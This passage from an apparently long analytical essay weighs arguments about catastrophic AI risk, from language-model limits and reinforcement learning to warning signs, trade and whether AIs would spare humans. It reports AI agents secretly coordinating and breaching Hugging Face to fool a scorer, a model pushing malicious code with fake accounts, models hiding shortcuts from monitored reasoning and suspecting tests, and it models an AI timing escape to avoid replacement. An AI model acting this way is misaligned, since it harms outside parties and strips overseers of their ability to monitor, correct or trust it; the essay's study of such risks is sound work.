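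The proof is a more serious problem for Byrnes's claim in February that language models struggle more the further they get from their training data. He attributed their success at Olympiad problems to the tens of thousands of similar problems with published solutions. That explanation works much less well for the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. Claude then made dozens of surprising moves of its own and "far outpaced" him near the end. The argument builds on a known proof of a related result, but most human mathematics also builds on earlier proofs.

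The proof also came quickly. By Alpöge's timeline, the advances leading to it began with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ended on 16 November. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement they still expected it in about 2035.

Yudkowsky thinks this proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence than AI's earlier successes in mathematics, because people might have suspected that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research.

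But Byrnes's main doubt was about things that are hard to test. He points out that people invented mathematics without proof checkers, by his account by building one new concept on another for thousands of years. Six weeks of computer-checked work, with a mathematician choosing where to start, is very different from that. So the 2026 results are strong evidence against the broad claim that language models can't do anything really new, but they leave the narrower claim about open-ended discovery largely untested.

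They do weaken one of his reasons for the narrower claim. Byrnes thinks that a language model can't build on its own new ideas for months unless they enter its weights, because the model can consider only a limited amount of text at a time. The enormous Lean proof suggests a way around this limit. A model can save a result in a file, have a computer check it, and use it later without rereading the argument. Outside mathematics, though, computers can check few results that reliably.

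On balance, the proof makes it more likely that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe will be a language model or something close to one. It also makes it more likely that language models will discover the kind of AI that replaces them.

### Change within language models

Language models could also lose the reassuring features even if no other kind of system replaces them. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, especially on tasks whose results a program can check. According to Transformer, this training accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and using computers, although most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining.

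Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning changes a model less than the computing power spent on it suggests. Pretraining corrects the model after every word, whereas a long reinforcement learning task may yield only a pass or a fail. In February he cited an experiment that gave models a thousand attempts at each problem before they had any reinforcement learning. Usually at least one attempt contained the answer that the reinforced model gave on its first try. Making a one-in-a-thousand answer the normal one takes only about ten bits of information, because 2^10 is 1,024. Finding such an answer with an untrained network would take hundreds or thousands of bits, and pretraining had already supplied nearly all of them. Other researchers got similar gains without reinforcement learning by changing how they chose among a pretrained model's outputs.

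This is encouraging for alignment by default, since it suggests that reinforced models still mostly draw on human text. But Byrnes warned that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the companies' newest methods, and small changes add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the pretrained model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing well at each step. It would complete the whole task once in 10^300 tries, or effectively never. So a reinforced model might sound human in every paragraph it writes and still carry out long plans unlike anything a pretrained model would produce.

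Those experiments also measured ability rather than character, on which the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's work on models that learned to cheat suggests that reinforcement can damage a model's human-like good character, but telling the model the cheating is allowed can prevent much of the damage. Byrnes thinks companies have learned to limit the ruthlessness that reinforcement introduces, which was worse in early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. But he doubts they could keep doing so if reinforcement supplied most of a model's abilities.

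Vaid's 2026 experiments are harder to interpret. Agents that copied a teammate's successful cheat were behaving badly in a rather human way, so a model can stay human-like without being safe.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing as it works, would be a bigger break with today's models. One commenter suggested a simple way to approximate it. A million copies of a model could each work for a week, gaining about 19,000 years of experience in total, and the developer could use that experience to train the next version a month later.

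Byrnes doubts that this would work for long. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns nothing, because it already predicts that output as well as possible. To improve, it needs some way to keep good ideas and discard bad ones. If the model judges its own ideas, he expects it to become confident in its mistakes and gradually get worse. If the ideas are selected by their results, the training becomes a kind of reinforcement, and he expects the model to become more ruthless the longer the training continues. He therefore thinks developers couldn't build a model with both strong continual learning and good character.

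This seems too strict, because developers could also filter by conduct, discarding any success that a model achieved by cheating or harming someone. That requires them to recognize bad conduct, which is easier if they can read the model's reasoning. Pachocki reports that reading it is becoming a less reliable check, and AISI found that models often left their cheating out of what they wrote. The Riemann proof is a harmless example of people relying on work they can't follow. Although a computer could verify the proof, it couldn't verify a plan to run a hospital in the same way.

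### Which features are likely to last

Of the four features, the need for heavy computing seems the most stable. Byrnes's estimate depends on his theory of the brain, and nobody has built anything like the AI it describes. The best-funded alternatives all seem to need a lot of data or computing power.

Human text will probably remain the starting point for training as long as language models lead the field, because it is such an easy source of knowledge. But some researchers want to build AI without it. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised over $1 billion in 2026 for a company that aims to build superintelligence from experience alone, without imitating people. Marblestone thinks humanity may have "dodged a bullet" when language models became commercially successful before systems of that kind.

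Fixed weights are less likely to last, because an AI that can learn on the job is worth more to its owner. If developers collect experience and train a new version every month, they can still test each version before releasing it. But if every copy changes from hour to hour, Byrnes's objection to relying on such tests applies in full.

Readable reasoning seems the least likely of the four features to carry over to later systems, since it is already becoming less reliable in models that have the other three. This is a problem for optimists because fixed weights and readable reasoning are the features that let developers check whether an AI's aims are as good as they seem. Heavy computing needs make it easier to find out who is building powerful AI, but they don't reveal its aims.

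## Whether dangerous failures will show early and be acted on

Developers read a model's reasoning because they hope to notice problems while they are still small. The visible-failure premise is that problems will be noticeable and survivable at first, and that people will act on them.

Three kinds of optimism depend on the premise that dangerous failures will show early and be acted on. People who trust markets expect customers to abandon a company whose AI has harmed someone. People who trust governments expect regulators to act after an incident, as aviation authorities do after a crash. Developers expect to fix faults as they find them, an approach OpenAI relies on. But customers, regulators and engineers can't respond to a fault nobody has noticed. The premise also matters to forecasters who say a demonstration of danger would change their minds.

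### Five links

A failure makes people safer only if five things happen:

1. The failure comes early, before any AI is strong enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Somebody detects it.
3. Somebody traces it to its real cause.
4. The people responsible respond.
5. Their response also works on stronger systems.

Suppose each of these five has an 80% chance of happening, given that the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. For all five to have an 80% chance, each would need about a 96% chance.

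People would probably get more than one warning. Three independent warnings, each with a 33% chance of leading to a fix that works, would give about a 70% chance that at least one does. But the warnings aren't independent if the response fails at the same step every time, for example because a company always repairs the damaged software and never asks why its AI attacked it.

A fast takeoff hinders diagnosis, response and the testing of fixes more than detection, which software can do within minutes. It also leaves less time for early failures. If AI goes from clumsy to overwhelming in a month, the first serious failure may come only days before it is too late. A gradual takeoff removes these time limits, but for other reasons, failures could still come late, go undetected or be misdiagnosed, and people could still fail to respond or to test their fixes properly.

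### An AI that waits

A capable system with bad aims may behave well while it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Whether it does better to wait depends on what it expects to happen to it in the meantime. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of escaping its developers' control if it tries now. It would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 50% chance that its developers will replace it or change its aims before then. Waiting gives it a 30% chance overall, so it waits. If the chance of being replaced or changed is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, and it does better to try now. Developers who replace their models often may therefore see more early attempts, most of which will fail. Frequent replacement would not have this effect if the AI expected its successors to share its aims, because it could leave the attempt to them.

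Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits to reveal catastrophic failures in advance, and monitoring to show when people need to step in. AI Futures Project thinks such controls suit the early stages, when AI is close to human level, but will not contain a superintelligence. It compares the problem to espionage. A company can assume its spam filter isn't plotting against it, but an intelligence agency has to consider whether its own staff work for the enemy, and good computer security doesn't rule that out.

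### The attack on Hugging Face

The failures that came to light in 2026 mostly involved AI that cheated for an immediate reward, so they provide little evidence about an AI that waits to misbehave. They do show how well the argument's other steps hold up.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. During training in May, some of them discovered that they could use a system that supplied software packages to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May.

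In early July the agents' activity took the system down. Security staff closed one of the routes the agents had exploited, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, which also erased the notes. The managers in charge did not realise that agents had been using the system as a message board. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt system.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the new board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and a day later the company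 discovered that its own agents were responsible.

This failure came early and did limited damage, but nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs and the alarm. A takeoff lasting two months would have been almost over by then. OpenAI says it already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This gives optimists some encouragement, because extending a working tool to more tests is much easier than inventing one.

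Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, not to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, as many news reports said. The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped the agents, because they already had them.

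OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during training, which had then rewarded it. Impossible tasks made the cheating worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Similarly, when AISI staff accidentally made a test unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The diagnosis is more believable because two organisations came across the same trigger.

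In response, OpenAI now requires monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. It held back one large training run until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place.

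OpenAI's first round of fixes appears not to have been enough, since the company paused training again in September after its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also warns, "Future incidents may not resemble this one."

### When a model suspects a test

Testing can reveal a dangerous tendency before it does harm only if models behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

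The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model that was equally suspicious of ordinary customers would have no special reason to behave well in tests. We would need to know how much more often the model suspects a test when it is in one than when it is serving customers, and how its behavior changes when it suspects one.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has not published enough to show whether its models behave better or worse when they are aware of being tested, or by how much. In the company's own audits, this awareness shaped a choice by one model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such awareness will become harder to detect as models become more capable.

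Suspicion can make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack only a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

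Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that the model was not merely playing along with what it took to be a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake in real use.

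Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. If better training explains the improvement, the fix worked, but if the newer models just recognized the test, the fault may still be there and be harder to see.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Attempts to correct a model can also make its next failure harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

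Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's safety report. Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common over the same run. Anyone reading only the written reasoning would have seen a great improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and was not used for any product, and Google presents it as a reason not to penalize what models write. It is still worrying, because the model became harder to monitor without needing a secret plan.

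*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies, described the ability to read a model's reasoning as valuable but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance, since a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning can't easily hide what it is doing. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over very long stretches. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

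### Who responds, and how quickly

Politicians reacted to the Hugging Face attack almost at once. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and two days later Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reported on a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, senators demanded information from the company, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

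Passing a law takes much longer. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that agreement was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not expect quick results. By early December, none of the main federal proposals had become law.

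Something other than the most dramatic failure may prompt people to act. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher did the most to bring about one bipartisan bill.

States have moved faster, mainly by requiring companies to report incidents. California has required reports within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require them within 72 hours from January 2027. These rules should help outsiders learn about failures, but only the ones companies notice. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, used powers it already had. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. An investigation like this could change what companies do without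 a new law, but this one had not yet produced a ruling.

Companies can respond within days, and they sometimes learn from one another. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic discovered that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. The disclosure helped Anthropic find these breaches, but they had gone unnoticed until then.

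It is uncertain how much of OpenAI's response was due to the attack. Fortune (2026) describes the August announcement as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, but quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also judged that its unreleased Astra model posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level of risk. This is a useful precedent for optimists, because such a rule can make a company stop when it measures a dangerous ability, before anything has gone wrong. However, the rule works only if the measurement is accurate and the company follows it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some releases, but that neither was stopping.

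Other warnings changed much less. Grok was back in service soon after its abusive posts in 2025. In May 2026, The Decoder reports, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped from their test environments or tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI's agents did both on a much larger scale two months later. The attack on Hugging Face may have had more effect than METR's report because its victim was outside the company that built the AI.

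### What early discoveries prove

Optimists can fairly reply that people found many of these tendencies early, often in tests, while the harm was still small. Researchers have known for a decade that AI will cheat for a reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote down what they were doing and why, and some refused to take part because they considered it unethical. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. This is good evidence that careless or impulsive misconduct shows up early.

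It is weaker evidence about dangerous tendencies in general, because a list of discoveries leaves out whatever nobody has discovered. Two teams could estimate how much is missing by searching independently. Suppose one team finds 20 tendencies and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The first team has found 80% of what the second team found, so its 20 are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. If only three had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the teams would have found only 32.

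The estimate assumes that tendencies missed by one team are no harder for the other team to find than the rest. That assumption may be reasonable for cheating, which models do often and for many reasons. It would fail for an AI that was waiting to misbehave until it was strong enough, because such an AI would behave well for both teams.

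## Optimistic arguments that survive a fast takeoff or a new kind of AI

An AI will wait for a chance to seize power only if power would help it achieve a goal. Some optimists doubt that a capable AI must have such a goal. Others argue that a takeover would be too difficult, that an AI would gain more from trade, or that people would survive a takeover. None of these arguments obviously depends on slow progress, language models or early warnings, so they might still hold where the four popular replies are weakest.

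### Whether capable AI must seek power

The standard case assumes that a system with goals will try to control anything that could help it achieve them. Grace thinks this follows only for a utility maximizer, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are. No physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so real systems are only like utility maximizers to some degree. A thermostat is hardly like one, while a system much closer to one would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

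Useful AI might stay far from that extreme. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. Buyers might even prefer such a machine, because an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal too cleverly will annoy its owner. Employers, similarly, often favour staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

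One commenter replied that an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor, so competition will favour the first. Grace's point about buyers also assumes they have time to discover the drawbacks of an overzealous AI while its surprises are still small. A fast takeoff might not give them that time.

Grace argues separately that a takeover is rarely worth the effort, even for a system that does pursue goals. Ruling the universe would probably help her find good romance, she writes, but it would take far too much effort for that purpose. An AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might sell people huge quantities of goods without mass murder ever being its best option. Many goals also end too soon to justify a takeover, just as someone trying to win a timed game of chess should not stop to gather resources.

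How reassuring this is depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed. Suppose an AI can score 100 by doing its ordinary job and 1,000 by taking over, and that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. It does better on average by behaving as long as its chance of success is below 10%. Grace accepts that a takeover would be easier for an AI than for her, but says it is an open question how much easier. This part of her argument applies to any kind of AI, but only until the AI becomes strong enough for a takeover attempt to be worth the risk.

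### Counting the possible schemers

A scheming AI pretends to have good aims so that it can gain power later. One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith has applied this to training. Only a fairly specific set of aims would make an AI behave well because its aims are good, but a schemer could have almost any long-term aim and still behave well until it had a chance to gain power. There are more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one.

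In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope showed that this reasoning gives a false answer in another case. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every possible way of answering the ones the network wasn't trained on is wrong. The same reasoning implies that the network will memorize its 992 answers and fail at the rest, but such networks do learn to add.

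Training can also reach the bad networks. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that did well on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and these networks were usually quite similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Training must therefore strongly favour some outcomes, and we can't learn which by counting the possibilities. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

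The best reply, from a commenter on their essay, is to weight each possibility by its simplicity. Addition is much simpler than millions of arbitrary answers, so the weighted argument correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But it still allows for schemers, because an AI with any long-term aim could give the right answers to pass training. More training examples would then show what the AI does in training but not why. The commenter granted that this matters only for an AI that can already plan well and understand its own situation.

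This reply seems right. Belrose and Pope have a good criticism of one argument for expecting scheming, but refuting that argument doesn't justify a probability of 0.1%. They do offer some positive reasons for a low estimate. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn behaviour that changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically at a subtle sign that it can now escape. But this is evidence about networks trained by gradient descent, as is Belrose's case for adjusting them directly. The criticism of the counting argument applies to any AI and any speed of takeoff, but the low estimate might not carry over to an AI that learns in a different way.

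### What intelligence cannot do by itself

Grace argues that people owe their power mostly to society and its accumulated knowledge, and only slightly to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a large organization can.

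Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance. Nobody can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Experiments and construction take time no matter how clever their designer is, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* answers that AI would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them, because systems of human ability could quickly come to rival human civilization in numbers and resources. The Manhattan Project then becomes a reason to worry, because a developer running a million copies of a capable AI would have ten times the project's workforce. Grace accepts that AI systems that were together as capable as a million human civilizations probably could take over. She thinks everything depends on how much thinking AI does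 and how much of it goes toward gaining power. In her hopeful version, it takes several decades for AI to do most of the world's thinking, so people get plenty of practice at handling its attempts to gain power, but a fast takeoff would take away those decades.

Killing everyone is harder than defeating everyone. People live in many places, and they currently run the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on. AI Impacts has published an argument that an AI that killed all humans might doom itself. That risk would deter only an AI with long-term goals, but an AI without them would have less reason to seize the world's resources.

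This is a fairly good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction before machines can maintain themselves, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover, because an AI that needs workers can rule them instead of killing them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt suggests that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people if they did take over, since they would find it harder to secure control by less violent means. Limits on what AI can do may therefore make a takeover less likely but increase the share of people killed if one happens.

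### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that AI will have the wrong goals and could fight a serious war. They propose to make peace more profitable for both sides.

At present an AI is its owner's property. An owner who finds that it has the wrong goals will want to delete or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to attack first. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack, and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000.

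A treaty would not solve this, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Granting this right would leave people worse off, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, and each bargain leaves both sides better off. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

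The model ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required, but no number is enough if each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before. Even an endless series would then be worth only 3/0.01, or 300, which is far less than 5,000. For trade to be worth more than that, the discount would have to be below 0.06% per exchange. The same calculation applies if the AI doesn't discount but sees a 1% chance, after every exchange, that trade will end. Their numbers are only illustrative, but peace does depend on both sides expecting trade to last a very long time.

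A fast takeoff undermines that expectation. An AI that expects to be overwhelmingly strong next year may plan to trade only until then, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still can. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves or copy themselves freely. They also want AIs to have legal duties, which courts could enforce because an AI with property has something to lose. But they describe legal change as slow and laborious, so lawmakers would have to act well before the takeoff began.

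Trade also requires that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for what it values most. But if the AI were short of energy, people would be using up what it needed, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

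Comparative advantage explains why the lawyer hires the accountant instead of ignoring him, but not why she doesn't rob him. That depends on how much a fight would destroy and who would probably win. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% from fighting, and people could bargain for no more than about 2%. That might still make everyone rich, but the share falls toward zero as the AI gets stronger.

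Salib and Goldstein say much the same about what they call high-power AI, which could win while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trade. Rights would make no difference to such a system. They propose rights for moderate-power AI, which is strong enough to be a serious threat but not to win that easily, and they think AI could become very powerful before it left this range. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace, such as the lower level of religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. But neither group could have wiped out the other without losses of its own. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* has a similar limitation. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that AI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, but the patterns it relies on come from agents that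 are powerful enough to affect one another.

The argument from trade holds up better against a new kind of AI than against a fast takeoff. It requires only that the AI respond sensibly to incentives, as the ruthless planner Byrnes expects would. But the sudden takeoff he also expects might leave hardly any time for trade.

### The price of sparing people

The argument that AIs might spare people because doing so takes few resources gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, while the other arguments get weaker. The more an AI controls, the smaller the fraction of it that people need. Greenblatt supposes that AIs have already taken over and are expanding their industry as fast as possible, eventually into space. By default this would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and deprive the AIs of well under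 a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the AIs to do it.

Greenblatt thinks AIs might have picked up this wish in training, or might have it because they expect to meet aliens who would reward them for it. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would fail to protect people at about 20%. It might fail if the AIs were too impatient to accept any delay, or if rival AIs were racing one another and could not agree to slow down. The AIs might also neglect it, as human organizations often neglect small, easy priorities. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

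Some people would die in other ways, especially during the takeover itself. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He calls these rough notes on a very speculative subject.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth merely because doing so would take few of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault will not send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. This counters anyone who relies only on how little the AIs would give up. Greenblatt doesn't, since he also expects everyone to die if the AIs have no motive at all to spare them. The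 disagreement is about how likely a suitable motive is, and one reader of Greenblatt's notes could not put the probability above 10% to 15%.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's slight concern for humans would probably be of the wrong kind. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that people who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit people to suit its other preferences. Or it might count all animals as nearly equal and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous.

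These examples count more against a good future than against survival, because in many of them people are still alive, though in a world they would hate. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts someone as dead if an AI changes them drastically without their consent, so he would count some of the survivors in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples as dead.

The risk of sparing people might also matter more to an AI than the resources needed to do so. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the first might find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against a second. An AI that controlled every chip factory could presumably prevent this without killing anyone, but people would then live under permanent supervision. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that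 people would fight back rather than just die as a side effect of industrial growth. He therefore expects a takeover to end in either relatively few deaths or extinction, and considers outcomes in between unlikely.

This argument survives a fast takeoff and depends only partly on the kind of AI. An AI that had learned little from people would be less likely to pick up any concern for them, though it might still hope for a reward from aliens. But the argument assumes a successful takeover, and a permanent loss of human control is an AI catastrophe, so at best it shows that the catastrophe might not be extinction.

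### Concepts that any learner would find

Wentworth, who warned about worlds where trial and error fails, has also worked on a more hopeful idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but predicting how it will affect the rest of the room takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. The other details get lost in noise before they reach anything far away. If *X* is the exact state of the air, *Y* is something at a distance and *f*(*X*) is the short summary, then *P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*)). This means that anyone who knows the summary learns nothing more about *Y* from the details.

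According to the hypothesis, the world is full of such summaries, and very different learners will discover mostly the same ones because they are useful. This would help explain how a toddler can learn the word "dog" from a few examples, since the child would already have the concept and need only its name.

If human values are also a concept of this kind, researchers might be able to find that concept inside any capable AI and make the AI's goals refer to it. They would not have to start again when the design changed, and a fast takeoff wouldn't matter much if they had the method ready beforehand.

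The argument is weakest in assuming that values are enough like temperature. Two people who agree about which animals are dogs may disagree completely about what is fair. A mind that had no need for fairness might not have a simple concept of it, or might have one that differs from ours in rare but important cases. It could also have the concept without caring about it, as Soares objected to Pope and Belrose. Wentworth was cautious too. He drew on this idea in *Alignment By Default*, where he gave the low estimate.

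Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers would not need to list every human desire, because an AI could in principle have a goal that points to whatever people are trying to achieve. But they call this "a pipe dream" for AI that developers grow by training and do not understand. Shared concepts would make it easier to give an AI such a goal, but someone would still have to discover how.

### Social drives for a brain-like AI

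Byrnes is working on the problem for the AI he fears most, one that learns as a brain does. He expects such an AI to be ruthless by default. Most people, however, care about their friends and what others think of them, so he infers that something in the brain's reward function, the built-in system that makes some experiences feel good and others bad, produces these social drives. If he can work out how, developers could build something similar into a brain-like AI.

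This has a great advantage over most plans for controlling AI, because kindness already exists in systems of roughly the kind he has in mind. But some people are ruthless despite having much the same brain design as everyone else, and even ordinary people sometimes behave badly once nobody can stop them. Human social drives also include spite and a desire for status, which developers would presumably want to leave out. And people have had these drives only among others of similar strength, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a mind that needs nobody's help would behave.

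In February 2026 Byrnes reported a lot of progress on human social instincts, and said he had spent the previous six months connecting it to reinforcement learning. He did not yet have a finished recipe. Even a finished one would help only if he published it before someone built this kind of AI and everyone who built one chose to use it. The second condition would be hard to meet if training such an AI is as cheap as he expects.

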